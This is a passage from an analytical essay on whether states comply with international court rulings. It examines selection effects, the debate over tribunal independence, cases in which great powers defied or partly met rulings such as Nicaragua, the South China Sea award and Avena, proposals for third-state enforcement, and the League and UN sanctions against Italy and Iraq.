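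A winning state does not always need a great power to press the loser to comply. Nigeria at first refused to give up the Bakassi Peninsula to Cameroon, a much smaller country. It withdrew after four years of talks mediated by the UN Secretary-General's office, and a joint commission supervised the transfer. Libya initially rejected the Aouzou judgment and reportedly reinforced its troops, then negotiated a withdrawal with Chad. The Security Council sent observers to monitor the withdrawal, which required at least that no permanent member veto the mission. Webb describes outside help with mediation and monitoring in these two cases but mentions no sanctions.

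Paulson thinks Libya might have followed the ruling more faithfully if other countries had paid attention. Libya received little praise for accepting a hard judgment, so it may have felt little pressure not to get around it quietly afterwards. This is speculation, but it fits Guzman's theory that reputation affects compliance only when others are watching.

None of the counts records whether a great power supported, ignored or opposed each judgment, so a change in the overall rate cannot show how much such support affects compliance. Garay and colleagues expect this question to become more urgent because weaker states are bringing more cases and are slightly more likely to win them. A favorable ruling strengthens a weaker state's legal claim but gives it no additional way to pressure a losing state that refuses to comply.

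### Which disputes reach a court

A compliance rate also depends on which disputes end in a judgment. States can withhold consent, settle early or never sue, so the disputes that courts decide are not a random sample. Statisticians call the resulting distortion a selection effect.

Suppose that a hundred disputes arise, eighty with low stakes for the loser and twenty with high stakes. Losers obey all of the low-stakes rulings and half of the high-stakes ones. Losers behave the same way in every row below, and only the mix of cases changes.

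| What states do | Judgments | Obeyed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take every dispute to court | 100 | 90 | 90 percent |
| Refuse consent in 18 of the costly disputes | 82 | 81 | 99 percent |
| Settle 70 of the cheap disputes beforehand | 30 | 20 | 67 percent |

A court can have a nearly perfect compliance record if states trust it only with trivial matters. The most useful court might have the lowest compliance rate, if governments can predict its rulings well enough to settle the easy disputes out of court, leaving it the harder ones. The fall in compliance from 80 to 60 percent that Paulson reports, even if real, could be due to either a weaker court or harder cases.

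Llamzon speculates that compliance improved after *Nicaragua* largely because the International Court of Justice became more cautious about claiming jurisdiction. If so, the good record after 1986 is partly due to the Court declining to decide some disputes.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that many treaties have good compliance records because they require little more than governments would have done anyway. They define the depth of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what a state would do without it. Deeper treaties should need more enforcement, since governments gain more by cheating on them. Helfer and Slaughter similarly argue that a court policing a demanding treaty could change a great deal with a moderate or even low rate of compliance.

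The least demanding rulings are those that impose no obligation, as was true of five judgments in Webb's list. Counting those five as obeyed would raise her rate of full compliance from 38 to 56 percent, even though no additional government had changed its behaviour.

Obedience to rulings that transfer territory is harder to dismiss as shallow. Nigeria had contested Bakassi for at least twenty years, and Libya had gone to war over the Aouzou Strip. But a sceptic can reply that states often submit border disputes because they would rather accept a range of outcomes, including the loss of territory, than keep fighting. Frequent obedience in boundary cases is good evidence that courts can end disputes that both sides want to end, but weaker evidence of how a government that never wanted to be in court will respond to a ruling.

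### Do states obey the tribunals they control?

Posner and Yoo base a theory of tribunal design on this point about consent. They call a tribunal dependent if the disputing states pick its members for a single case, as in traditional arbitration. An arbitrator who wants to be chosen again has a reason to seek an outcome that both sides will accept. Judges with fixed terms do not need the parties' approval and may instead follow their own ideals or the interests of other states. Posner and Yoo expect losing states to ignore these judges' rulings more often. They score a tribunal's independence from zero to five, with one point each for compulsory jurisdiction, a permanent body, fixed terms, no guaranteed judge from each party's country, and a right for third states to intervene.

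States consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction in different ways, so researchers can compare compliance within one institution. Posner and Yoo used data for 1947 to 2003 collected by Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams.

| Form of consent | Disputes with a judgment | Complied | Did not comply | Not coded | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special agreement | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 86 percent |
| Treaty clause | 47 | 9 | 6 | 32 | 60 percent |
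| General declaration | 30 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 40 percent |

The rates fall in the order the theory predicts. Chance is a weak explanation for the gap between special agreements and declarations. If the form of consent did not matter, the probability of a difference this large would be about 3 percent by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The missing data are a bigger problem. The 40 percent figure rests on ten disputes, and depending on the outcomes of the twenty uncoded ones, the true rate could be anywhere from 13 to 80 percent. Posner and Yoo also concede that states may submit mainly simple or low-stakes disputes by special agreement. The kind of dispute, rather than the judges' dependence on the parties, would then explain the pattern.

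A catalogue of 467 arbitrations between 1794 and 1989 records whether the loser complied in only 220 of them. The loser did so in 206 of those, or 94 percent. If the loser defied the ruling in every case with no information, the compliance rate across all 467 would be 44 percent.

Later judgments do not show the same pattern. Shigeru Oda, a long-serving ICJ judge, predicted that states would defy judgments in cases they had been forced to defend. Llamzon tested this on the judgments after *Nicaragua* in which the winner complained of non-compliance, and concluded that the form of consent was a poor predictor of compliance. Paulson found no link either. Of the five states in his later group that had signed special agreements, three complied only in part. These samples are also small, but they make it risky to generalize from the difference in the older data.

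Helfer and Slaughter object to the wider comparison between tribunals. Posner and Yoo left out at least fifteen international courts, thirteen of them permanent bodies with compulsory jurisdiction and judges on fixed terms. They also set aside the European Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights. Both courts score four out of five for independence, and Posner and Yoo themselves put their full-compliance rates at 82 and 80 percent respectively. They argue that Europe forms a political community, so its courts resemble domestic ones. Helfer and Slaughter reply that this community is very loose, since the human rights court then covered forty-five countries, including Russia, Turkey and Azerbaijan. The World Trade Organization's court, which scores five, also had a good record.

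The negative relationship between independence and compliance largely disappears when the European courts are included. But their success does not prove that independence causes compliance. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights scores three for independence, yet states complied fully with only 4 percent of its judgments, by Posner and Yoo's figures. Helfer and Slaughter, who never claimed that independence was enough, think it matters more whether private citizens can bring cases and whether domestic judges and politicians will take up the rulings.

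Helfer and Slaughter also point out that governments keep creating independent courts and using them. More than 80 percent of the cases that international tribunals had heard by 2002 dated from the previous thirteen years, while arbitration between states had become rarer since the 1930s. This is hard to reconcile with a theory that rational governments avoid judges they cannot control. It is weaker evidence about obedience, and Helfer and Slaughter accept that nobody yet knew whether the newest courts would be effective.

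Posner and Yoo's favourite modern example is the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries set up in 1981 after the hostage crisis. Each side appointed three of its nine judges, and those six chose the other three. The tribunal has dealt with nearly all of its roughly 3,900 claims and awarded American claimants more than $2 billion, generally with full compliance. Helfer and Slaughter doubt that the way the judges were chosen explains much of this compliance. Under the agreement, the United States had moved part of Iran's frozen assets into an account at a foreign bank, with instructions to pay the awards from it.

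## What happens when a permanent member loses or protects the loser

In July 2016, the day before a tribunal ruled on China's claims in the South China Sea, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison predicted that China would refuse to obey, as the other permanent members of the Security Council had done for decades. In *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict* (2016), he argued that no permanent member had ever accepted an international court's ruling that, "in their view", infringed its sovereignty or national security.

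This claim is hard to test. A government can reject a ruling and still comply with it. And because each government decides what infringes its sovereignty, a defender of the claim can say that a great power never much minded any ruling it obeyed. Chayes and Chayes made a similar complaint about sceptics who infer a state's interests from its behaviour. A fairer test is what each loser did, whatever it said about the court.

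| Ruling | Loser | What the loser had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua, 1986 judgment | United States | Stop backing rebels, pay compensation | Defied |
| *LaGrand*, 1999 order | United States | Delay an execution | Defied |
| *Avena*, 2004 judgment | United States | Review the cases of 51 Mexicans | Partly met |
| *Arctic Sunrise*, 2013 order | Russia | Release a ship and its crew | Met late |
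| *Arctic Sunrise*, 2017 award | Russia | Pay 5.4 million euros | Partly met, and late |
| Chagos, 2015 award | United Kingdom | Take account of Mauritius's rights in a marine reserve | Partly met |
| South China Sea, 2016 award | China | Respect Philippine rights at sea | Defied |
| Ukraine, 2022 order | Russia | Suspend the invasion | Defied |
| Gaza, 2024 orders | Israel | Let in aid, halt the Rafah offensive | Partly met on aid, defied on Rafah |

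Israel is not a permanent member, but it has the protection of one.

### Nicaragua against the United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed and financed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and the Central Intelligence Agency mined the country's harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) on 9 April 1984. Augusto Zamora, who served on Nicaragua's legal team, recounts in *The World Court Decision* that Washington had sent a letter three days earlier trying to exclude Central American disputes from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Zamora is openly partisan, but nobody disputes the letter. The judges gave it no effect in the case, because the United States had promised to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance.

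According to the chronology in the ICJ's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the Court upheld its jurisdiction in November 1984, and in January 1985 the United States announced it would take no further part in the case. On 27 June 1986 the judges rejected the American argument of collective self-defence. They held that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua's affairs, and that it must stop at once and pay compensation. They left the amount to negotiation or, if that failed, to a later stage of the case.

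In June 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled in Nicaragua v. United States that the United States must stop its unlawful acts against Nicaragua and pay reparations. The United States did neither. That October, Congress gave final approval to $100 million for the Contra rebels, most of it military aid, so American support grew after the judgment.

Nicaragua went to the Security Council twice. United Nations records show that on 31 July eleven members voted for a draft resolution, three abstained and the United States vetoed it. The draft needed only nine votes, so the veto alone defeated it. On 17 October Nicaragua asked for an emergency meeting over the failure to carry out the judgment, and on 28 October the United States vetoed a second draft, which demanded full and immediate compliance, according to Security Council Report's *January 2017 Monthly Forecast* (2017). Only these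 two vetoes concerned the judgment, although Allison writes of six vetoes of such resolutions.

A permanent member that loses a case at the ICJ can veto the enforcement of the judgment against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, as Britain did in 1947 when the Council recommended that it take its quarrel with Albania to the ICJ. But that duty does not cover decisions to enforce a judgment under Article 94, which is in a different chapter of the Charter.

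Garay and colleagues note that the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted the failed October draft almost word for word within a week. It repeated the call in each of the next three years. Such Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and the United States continued to insist that the Court had no jurisdiction.

Nicaragua dropped its compensation claim after a change of government. In February 1990 Nicaraguans voted out the Sandinistas and elected Violeta Chamorro, whom the United States had backed. According to Country Studies, on 13 March President George H. W. Bush lifted the trade embargo and announced a request to Congress for $300 million in emergency aid, with more than $200 million to follow the next year. The outgoing Nicaraguan parliament had passed a law to protect the claim, but the new government had repealed that law by the time it withdrew the case in September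 1991. Its letter to the Court cited agreements with Washington on economic development. Sojourners, an American Christian magazine, reported that Washington had pressed Chamorro's government to drop the suit since she took office, and that aid began to flow within days of the withdrawal.

*Do great powers comply with arbitral rulings?*, a column in the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, argues that the United States eventually complied because Nicaragua was satisfied with the settlement. It treats the roughly $500 million in aid as the price. That amount would more than cover the $370.2 million that Nicaragua gave in 1985 as its minimum direct losses, but only about 3 percent of a later Sandinista estimate of $17 billion, reported by Sojourners. The Court never fixed a sum. Bush also proposed the aid eighteen months before Nicaragua withdrew the case, as support for a friendly new government,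 and nobody presented it as reparation. Nicaragua's waiver ended any obligation to pay, but the United States had still not paid reparations.

Lan Nguyen and Truong Minh Vu argue in an article for AMTI, a research project on Asia's seas, that the publicity from the Council and the Assembly helped persuade Congress to cut off aid to the Contras in 1988. That is possible, though Congress had other reasons. In late 1986 Americans learned that White House officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed some of the profits to the Contras, and in August 1987 the Central American presidents agreed on a peace plan. Congress voted for military aid soon after the judgment and turned against the aid after these events, so the judgment itself probably contributed little.

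### Why the Council has never used its power

The Security Council has never ordered measures under Article 94 to enforce an ICJ judgment. Garay and colleagues treat Nicaragua's request of October 1986 as the only time a state formally invoked the article. Other scholars also count Britain's 1951 complaint over an interim order against Iran and Bosnia's 1993 request over one against Yugoslavia. The Council postponed the British complaint until the Court ruled on its own jurisdiction, and the Court found that it had none. In Bosnia's case, the Council noted the Court's order in a resolution about the war but relied on its general powers over threats to peace.

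The veto directly blocked one attempt at enforcement. Its wider effect is harder to measure, because a winner who expects a veto may never ask the Council to enforce the ruling. Some winners had other reasons not to ask. Cameroon got Bakassi through mediation, and the Council used its ordinary powers, with the consent of both sides, to send observers to watch Libya leave the Aouzou Strip.

According to Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council's work, another reason is that Council members dislike handing matters to bodies whose decisions they cannot predict. The permanent members have also sometimes seen the Court as hostile to their interests. The Council has avoided even steps that commit it to much less than enforcement does. By 2017 it had recommended only once that states take a dispute to the Court, in the British quarrel with Albania, and had asked for only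 one advisory opinion, on South Africa's presence in Namibia.

### The South China Sea award

China claims most of the South China Sea, marking the boundary with dashes on its maps. In 2013 the Philippines brought a case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets a member start arbitration on many questions even if the other side refuses to take part. China did not take part, arguing that the dispute was about sovereignty over land, which the convention does not cover.

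On 12 July 2016 the arbitrators ruled almost entirely for the Philippines. They did not decide who owns the islands and reefs, but found that China had no historic right to the resources inside its line where the convention gives them to other states. They also found that none of the disputed Spratly Islands was large or habitable enough to qualify for a 200-mile economic zone, and that China had interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration and damaged coral reefs by building artificial islands. Erickson (2016) counts Chinese breaches of at least fourteen provisions of the convention and of six rules on preventing collisions at sea.

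China declared the award void. It has kept its artificial islands and built up military bases on them. It did yield on one point for a time, allowing Filipino fishermen back to Scarborough Shoal, a reef its ships had kept them from. This followed a visit to Beijing in October 2016 by Rodrigo Duterte, then president of the Philippines. But Duterte had set the award aside to improve relations, and China never said it was obliged to allow access. Chinese ships later restricted access again, and in September 2023 they laid a floating barrier across the shoal's entrance.

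Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who succeeded Duterte in 2022, invoked the award again, and confrontations became more violent. Chinese coast guards fired water cannon at Philippine vessels, and a Filipino sailor lost his thumb in June 2024 when they boarded navy boats taking supplies to an outpost at Second Thomas Shoal. The next month the two governments reached a provisional arrangement for supply trips, which eased the tension there but did not settle whose rights prevail. In August 2025 two Chinese ships collided near Scarborough Shoal while one was chasing a Philippine patrol vessel, and in September China announced a nature reserve on the shoal. Southeast Asian governments and China have been discussing a code of conduct at sea for over twenty years and had set 2026 as their target for it.

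The United States supported the ruling, though it has never joined the convention. In July 2020 it aligned its position on China's maritime claims with the award, and the following month it restricted exports to twenty-four Chinese companies that had helped build the artificial islands. Those restrictions are the closest thing to enforcement in the case, and they did not make China give up anything. A great power's backing may help the winner much less when the loser is also a great power.

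Yet the award did give other governments a common legal position. Indonesia cited it in a May 2020 note to the UN that rejected China's line. Australia, and then Britain, France and Germany together, filed notes that used similar reasoning. Some of these governments had been more guarded before. The change in what they say is documented, but the award's role in causing it is an inference, since China's behaviour at sea also gave them reasons to speak up. An article in China-US Focus cites how hard China worked to recruit friends and limit public pressure as evidence that the ruling mattered. China also stayed in the convention and has tried to win acceptance for its own reading of it. A government that thought the law worthless would be unlikely to do all this, although lobbying is much easier than giving up a reef.

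Richard Heydarian, a Philippine political scientist, had hoped for more. In The National Interest's *Can China Really Ignore International Law?* he suggested bringing further lawsuits and asking the UN's seabed agency to revoke China's mining licences. Nguyen and Vu were more cautious. They warned against expecting China to change its position as other great powers had, because the dispute was long-standing and involved several rival claimants, and China would lose a lot by backing down.

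### Losing, objecting and then doing part of it

Russia's dispute over the *Arctic Sunrise* was much smaller. In September 2013 Russian forces seized the Dutch-flagged ship after Greenpeace activists aboard it had protested at an oil platform. In November the Netherlands won an interim order from an international tribunal requiring Russia to release the ship and crew once a bond was posted. Russia denied that the tribunal had jurisdiction, refused to attend and did not obey at once. About a month later its parliament passed an amnesty that covered the activists, and they went home. The ship returned the next summer.

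President Putin attributed the releases to Russian law, not to the tribunal. His reasons don't matter under the definition of compliance used here, and Russia did what the order required, though late. The order may not have influenced him, since Russia was about to host the Winter Olympics in Sochi and had its own motive for clearing up an embarrassment.

Allison was right when he wrote that Russia had refused to compensate the Netherlands. Arbitrators set the sum at 5.4 million euros in 2017, and the two countries settled in May 2019. Russia agreed to pay half, according to the Inquirer column. The settlement is weak evidence against Allison's claim, because 2.7 million euros is a trivial sum for the Russian state and the payment did not require Russia to change how it polices the Arctic.

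The United States complied in part with the ICJ in two death-penalty disputes. Under a 1963 treaty, police must tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate. Arizona sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death without telling them of this right. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. On 3 March, the day Arizona had set for Walter's execution, the ICJ ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep him alive. The State Department forwarded the order to Arizona's governor without comment, the US Supreme Court declined to intervene, and Arizona executed Walter that day.

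Germany continued the case and won in 2001. The judges accepted an American programme to train police as a sufficient general assurance against future breaches, but added that Germans who received severe sentences after such a breach must get a review. Mexico then sued over its own citizens on death row, and in the 2004 *Avena* judgment the Court ordered the same kind of review for fifty-one of them.

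In 2005 President George W. Bush tried to comply with the *Avena* ruling by instructing state courts to carry it out, but Texas refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the US Supreme Court sided with Texas. Chief Justice Roberts concluded that *Avena* "does not by itself constitute binding federal law" (quoted in DIPublico's *Domestic Enforcement of Decisions of International Tribunals*). The Court also held that the president could not make it binding without Congress. Congress passed no law, and Texas executed José Medellín that August despite a new interim order from the ICJ. Oklahoma's governor, by contrast, commuted the sentence of Osbaldo Torres, another of the fifty-one, in 2004 and cited the ruling among his reasons.

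In *LaGrand* the federal government had told the Supreme Court that the ICJ's order was not binding. *Avena* is harder to fit into Allison's account of a government that weighs its sovereignty and refuses, because this time the executive branch wanted to obey, and the obstacles were state governments and American constitutional law. Koh's theory that rulings take hold through domestic institutions helps explain the outcomes in both Oklahoma and Texas. Congress, however, was probably not powerless. No foreign state could impose serious consequences for inaction, and Mexico's main support was a General Assembly resolution that called for compliance in December 2018, fourteen years after the judgment.

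Washington also prevented a repeat of the suit by withdrawing in 2005 from the agreement that had let Germany and Mexico sue. It had earlier ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction after the judges agreed to hear Nicaragua's case. France had done the same in January 1974, after the Court ordered it to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand. Smaller states can also withdraw their consent, but they have a greater need for courts to protect them from stronger states.

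### The Chagos Islands

Britain separated the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, from its colony of Mauritius in 1965 and later removed their inhabitants. The largest island, Diego Garcia, has an American military base. In 2010 Britain declared a marine reserve around the islands, and in 2015 arbitrators found that it had not taken proper account of Mauritius's rights. Allison wrote a year later that Britain had disregarded the award and that the reserve was still in place. According to the Inquirer column's reply, Britain promptly promised to comply and offered consultations.

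Both can be right. The arbitrators faulted the way Britain had created the reserve, but they left the two states to negotiate its future, so Britain did not defy the ruling just by keeping the reserve. But an offer to talk is only the start of compliance, and the talks did not settle the matter.

In 2019 the ICJ advised that Britain's separation of the Chagos Islands from Mauritius had been unlawful and that Britain must end its administration of them as rapidly as possible. The advisory opinion was not binding, and Britain ignored the six-month deadline that the General Assembly then set. But in 2021 a law-of-the-sea tribunal treated Mauritius's sovereignty over the islands as settled in a boundary case between Mauritius and the Maldives. Britain opened negotiations with Mauritius in 2022. In May 2025 it signed a treaty under which it would hand over the islands and lease back Diego Garcia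 for at least 99 years, at an average of about £101 million a year.

The treaty takes effect only after both countries ratify it. The American government welcomed it when Britain signed, but in January 2026 President Trump called it an act of "great stupidity". A handover would be the best evidence against Allison's argument, because a permanent member would have given up territory after judges ruled against it. It would also show how much the terms depended on a second great power, since Britain would sign only once the base was secure.

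### Rulings that great powers accepted

Graham Allison claimed that no permanent member of the Security Council has ever accepted an international court's ruling that, in its view, infringed its sovereignty or national security interests. France may be a counterexample. In 1953 the ICJ ruled that Britain had sovereignty over the Minquiers and Ecrehos, two groups of islets in the English Channel that France also claimed, and France accepted the ruling.

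In October 1984 five ICJ judges drew the sea boundary between the United States and Canada in the Gulf of Maine. The United States had claimed all of Georges Bank, a rich fishing ground, and received only part of it, but it respected the boundary. The following month the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against the United States, and within weeks the United States withdrew from the proceedings. Both responses came from the same government dealing with the same court, so great-power status alone cannot explain the difference.

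France and the United States had both submitted these disputes by special agreement, the form of consent with the highest compliance rate in Posner and Yoo's data. Both had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the winners, and the stakes, an islet or a fishing ground, were lower than in a war. The United States also lifted its steel tariffs in 2003 after losing at the World Trade Organization. A defender of Allison could say that the losers did not see any of these rulings as infringing their sovereignty or security. But the claim then becomes close to a truism, that great powers reject the rulings they find intolerable. A more useful claim is that no permanent member has promptly obeyed a ruling to stop a military operation, and the cases above contain no exception.

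### Orders to stop a war

In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, by thirteen votes to two, with only the Russian and Chinese judges against. Russia, which had stayed away from the hearing, claimed to be acting in self-defence and continued the war. Its veto as a permanent member ruled out action by the Security Council, where it had already blocked a resolution on the invasion in February.

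Western governments imposed enormous penalties on Russia, including a freeze on about $300 billion of its central bank's money. They were responding to the invasion and would probably have done the same without the Court, whose order came on 16 March, after the freeze had begun in February. In 2024 the judges decided that they had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claim that the invasion itself broke the Genocide Convention, which leaves a much narrower case. In terms of the earlier inequality, the sanction was severe and nearly certain, but Russia's leaders still thought that stopping would be worse for them.

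The Gaza orders concern a state with a great power behind it. South Africa sued Israel under the Genocide Convention in late December 2023, nearly three months into the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October. The Court issued three orders in 2024 without deciding whether Israel had committed genocide:

- On 26 January it told Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, to allow in humanitarian aid, and to report back within a month.
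- On 28 March it required much more aid, including through more land crossings.
- On 24 May it told Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah, in southern Gaza, and to keep the Rafah crossing open for aid.

Israel filed its report on the first order, denied any breach, and blamed aid shortages on the fighting and distribution failures. Garay and colleagues conclude that Israel did not comply with any of the three orders, but the source they cite is a Human Rights Watch statement from 26 February, before the second and third orders existed. Later events are better evidence for those two. Israel opened additional aid routes in the spring of 2024, which met part of the March order for a while. Its army kept advancing in Rafah, and the crossing there stayed shut. The May order is ambiguous because it covers military action that "may inflict" destructive conditions of life on Palestinians in Gaza.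 Israel maintained that its operation did not do this, and several judges agreed that the order allowed some fighting, but even on that reading Israel had to keep the crossing open.

Some effects of American support are on record. The United States vetoed four draft Security Council resolutions for a ceasefire between February 2024 and September 2025, so the Council could not order one on those terms. None of these drafts used Article 94. The United States also kept supplying weapons, and in April 2024 Congress approved billions of dollars in further military aid.

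On 4 April 2024, after an Israeli strike killed seven aid workers, President Biden told Prime Minister Netanyahu by telephone that American policy would depend on Israel's steps to protect civilians and aid. Within hours, Israel announced that it would open the Erez crossing and the port of Ashdod to aid. The Court's order a week earlier to open more crossings had not produced this result. The outcry over the strike may also have contributed, but the sequence suggests that, at least on aid, the American threat had more effect than the Court's order.

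It is unclear whether Israel would have stopped in Rafah if the United States had turned against it. In May 2024 President Biden held back a shipment of heavy bombs because he opposed a full assault on the city. Netanyahu replied that Israel would stand alone if it had to, and the offensive went ahead. This was a weak test of American pressure, since most deliveries continued. Two months earlier, the United States had abstained when the Security Council demanded a ceasefire for Ramadan, but the fighting continued. A truce took hold in October 2025 after heavy pressure from President Trump, but Hamas had also agreed to free its remaining hostages, so the truce cannot be credited to that pressure alone. Nobody involved presented it as obedience to the International Court of Justice.

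### Could other states enforce the Court's decisions?

Garay, Hathaway and Zhang propose enforcing rulings through countermeasures instead of through the Security Council. Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty or freezing another government's money, but that a state may take in response to an earlier wrong. The state that won in court can already use them against a loser that disobeys, but whether other states can do so is disputed.

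There is a two-step argument that any state may respond when another defies the International Court of Justice. The first step is that some obligations, such as the duty not to commit genocide, are owed to all states or to all members of a treaty, and the Court can identify these with authority. Gambia could sue Myanmar on this ground. The second, bolder step is that the duty to obey the Court is itself owed to all states. Because the UN Charter forbids states to settle disputes by force, every state has a stake in the peaceful alternative, and each act of defiance damages it. Any state could then respond, even if the original dispute was only about a boundary.

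The ICJ's Statute seems to prevent third states from enforcing a judgment, because it makes a decision binding only between the parties. Garay and colleagues reply that this rule determines who must comply, not to whom they owe compliance. Article 94 of the UN Charter provides that the winner "may" go to the Security Council, and they see nothing in it that forbids other routes. The US Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Medellín*, calling recourse to the Council the sole remedy.

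States have acted together against wrongs done to others. Western governments suspended landing rights for the Soviet airline Aeroflot in 1981 over repression in Poland, and European states cut off trade with Argentina in 1982 after it seized the Falkland Islands. In both cases, outsiders were responding to breaches of other rules, not punishing a state for disobeying the ICJ.

One objection is that the right would mostly benefit powerful states. An American asset freeze can cripple a small economy, while the United States may barely notice if Gambia suspends a treaty with it. Powerful states would also gain a legal justification for pressure they already wanted to apply, and would ignore their allies' defiance.

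Garay and colleagues acknowledge the risk but argue that weak states can act together. These states have more judgments to enforce because they have been bringing and winning more cases. Garay and colleagues suggest that the General Assembly set up a standing council to monitor compliance, recommend measures and lift them once the loser obeys. They also argue that uneven enforcement is better than none.

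The first answer removes the veto, but states would still be reluctant to impose sanctions. In the earlier example, ten states each gained 1 from a sanction that cost whoever imposed it 4, and a legal right changes neither figure. It may make sanctions easier to defend politically, because a sanction that follows a judgment looks less like bullying, and a standing council could help states share the burden. But Garay and colleagues insist that countermeasures be non-violent and proportionate to the injury, and they describe the injury to outsiders as fairly mild. Measures that mild might sway a small state that was already wavering, but they would hardly have moved Russia in 2022, when far harsher ones did not.

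Whether uneven enforcement is better than none depends on how it affects the Court. If only the enemies of great powers were punished for defying its judgments, other governments might see those judgments as weapons and stop consenting to its jurisdiction. Garay and colleagues do not test this, and there are too few cases to test it on.

The Hague Group comes closest to a test of enforcement without great-power backing. South Africa, Malaysia and other states formed it in January 2025 to support the ICJ's decisions on Gaza and the International Criminal Court's arrest warrants. Its members pledged to block arms shipments to Israel where these risked breaking international law, and to close their ports to ships that might carry fuel and weapons there. By July 2025 more than twenty countries had joined, but not Israel's main arms suppliers, the United States and Germany.

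## Sanctions and inspections ordered by the League of Nations and the Security Council

The Security Council has never enforced an ICJ judgment under Article 94, but it has often used its general powers over threats to peace to impose sanctions. Several followed an inspector's finding that a state had broken a disarmament obligation. A great power can help or obstruct at every step between the finding and the sanction.

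### From an inspector's finding to a sanction

In a nuclear case there are five steps:

1. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare what a state has declared with what they see, measure and sample.
2. The agency's director general reports any discrepancy to its board, on which thirty-five governments sit and none has a veto.
3. The board votes on whether the state has broken its obligations and whether to refer the matter to the Security Council.
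4. The Council votes on sanctions, which need nine votes and no veto.
5. Governments write the sanctions into national law, and their customs officers, banks and navies apply them.

When the Security Council imposes sanctions, it usually also sets up a sanctions committee of all its members and a panel of experts that looks for violations. The committee decides by consensus, so a single member can stall it.

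| Case | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1935 to 1936 | Finding, vote for sanctions | Execution: no oil embargo, Suez Canal left open |
| Iraq, 1990 to 1998 | All five steps, for several years | Agreement in the Council, from about 1997 |
| North Korea, 1993 to 2006 | Detection, referral | Vote: no sanctions until the first nuclear test |
| North Korea, from 2006 | Vote, until 2022 | Execution, then monitoring |
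| Syria, 2013 to 2014 | Destruction of declared chemical weapons | Detection of undeclared ones |
| Syria, from 2017 | Detection of chemical attacks | Vote: vetoes |
| Iran, from 2025 | Return of sanctions without a new vote | Detection and execution |

### Italy and the missing oil embargo

Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, on 3 October 1935, and the breach was clear without an inspection. Four days later the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, found that Italy had gone to war in violation of the League's Covenant. Some fifty member states accepted the finding within the week.

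The Covenant required members to cut off all trade and finance with an aggressor at once. But in 1921 members agreed that each government would judge for itself whether a breach had occurred, and that sanctions could come in stages. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, a committee therefore drew up proposals for sanctions, which most members began to apply on 18 November. They stopped arms sales and loans to Italy, stopped importing nearly all Italian goods, and banned exports to Italy of pack animals, rubber, tin, aluminium and several other metals.

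The list left out oil, coal and steel. The committee included only goods that League members largely controlled, because it reasoned that outsiders such as the United States and Germany would supply anything else that members refused to sell. As a result, members could not sell Italy iron ore but could sell it steel. The list did include aluminium, which Winston Churchill later pointed out was one of the few metals Italy had in surplus.

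Oil mattered most, because Italy produced almost none and its army in Africa depended on trucks and aircraft. In February 1936 League experts estimated that a universal embargo would take effect in three to three and a half months. They thought it could also work if the United States merely held its exports at their normal level. But Mussolini, Italy's dictator, had signaled that he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war. The British and French foreign ministers had already tried in December to appease him by offering a large part of Abyssinia. In March German troops marched into the Rhineland, and France, which wanted Italy's help against Germany, would not risk a further quarrel. The League's members never adopted the oil embargo. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini admitted in 1938 that it would have forced him to withdraw within a week. This account is second-hand, and a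 week is much shorter than the experts' estimate.

Italy also sent its troops and supplies through the Suez Canal, which Britain could have closed from its bases in Egypt. An 1888 treaty promised passage to all ships even in wartime, although lawyers could argue that the Covenant took priority. The larger obstacle was the risk of a naval war with Italy. British admirals expected to win, but feared losing ships they might need against Japan.

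The United States was not a member of the League, so the sanctions did not bind it. Under a new neutrality law, President Roosevelt stopped arms sales to both sides, which hurt Abyssinia more because Italy made its own weapons. His government asked American companies not to sell Italy more oil than usual, but had no legal power to stop them, and exports rose. Britain and France could therefore argue that an oil embargo would lose their own traders a market and leave Italy supplied. This was partly an excuse, since closing the Suez Canal required no American help. The two governments, which led the League, thought that defending Abyssinia would do too much harm to their own interests.

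The sanctions harmed Italy, which lost export earnings and ran down its gold reserves. But its army took the Abyssinian capital on 5 May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions in July.

### Iraq, where the permanent members agreed

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, as the Cold War was ending, and no permanent member was willing to protect Iraq. The Security Council demanded a withdrawal the same day. Four days later it ordered an embargo on nearly all trade, this time including oil. Turkey and Saudi Arabia shut the pipelines that carried Iraqi oil across their territory, and on 25 August the Council authorised navies to stop ships at sea.

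Iraq stayed in Kuwait despite the embargo. On 29 November the Security Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted in favour, China abstained, and Cuba and Yemen voted against. The United States then cut almost all its aid to Yemen. An American-led coalition began bombing in January and had driven Iraq out by the end of February, so nobody knows whether the embargo would have worked with more time. Other governments covered about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion that the war cost the United States.

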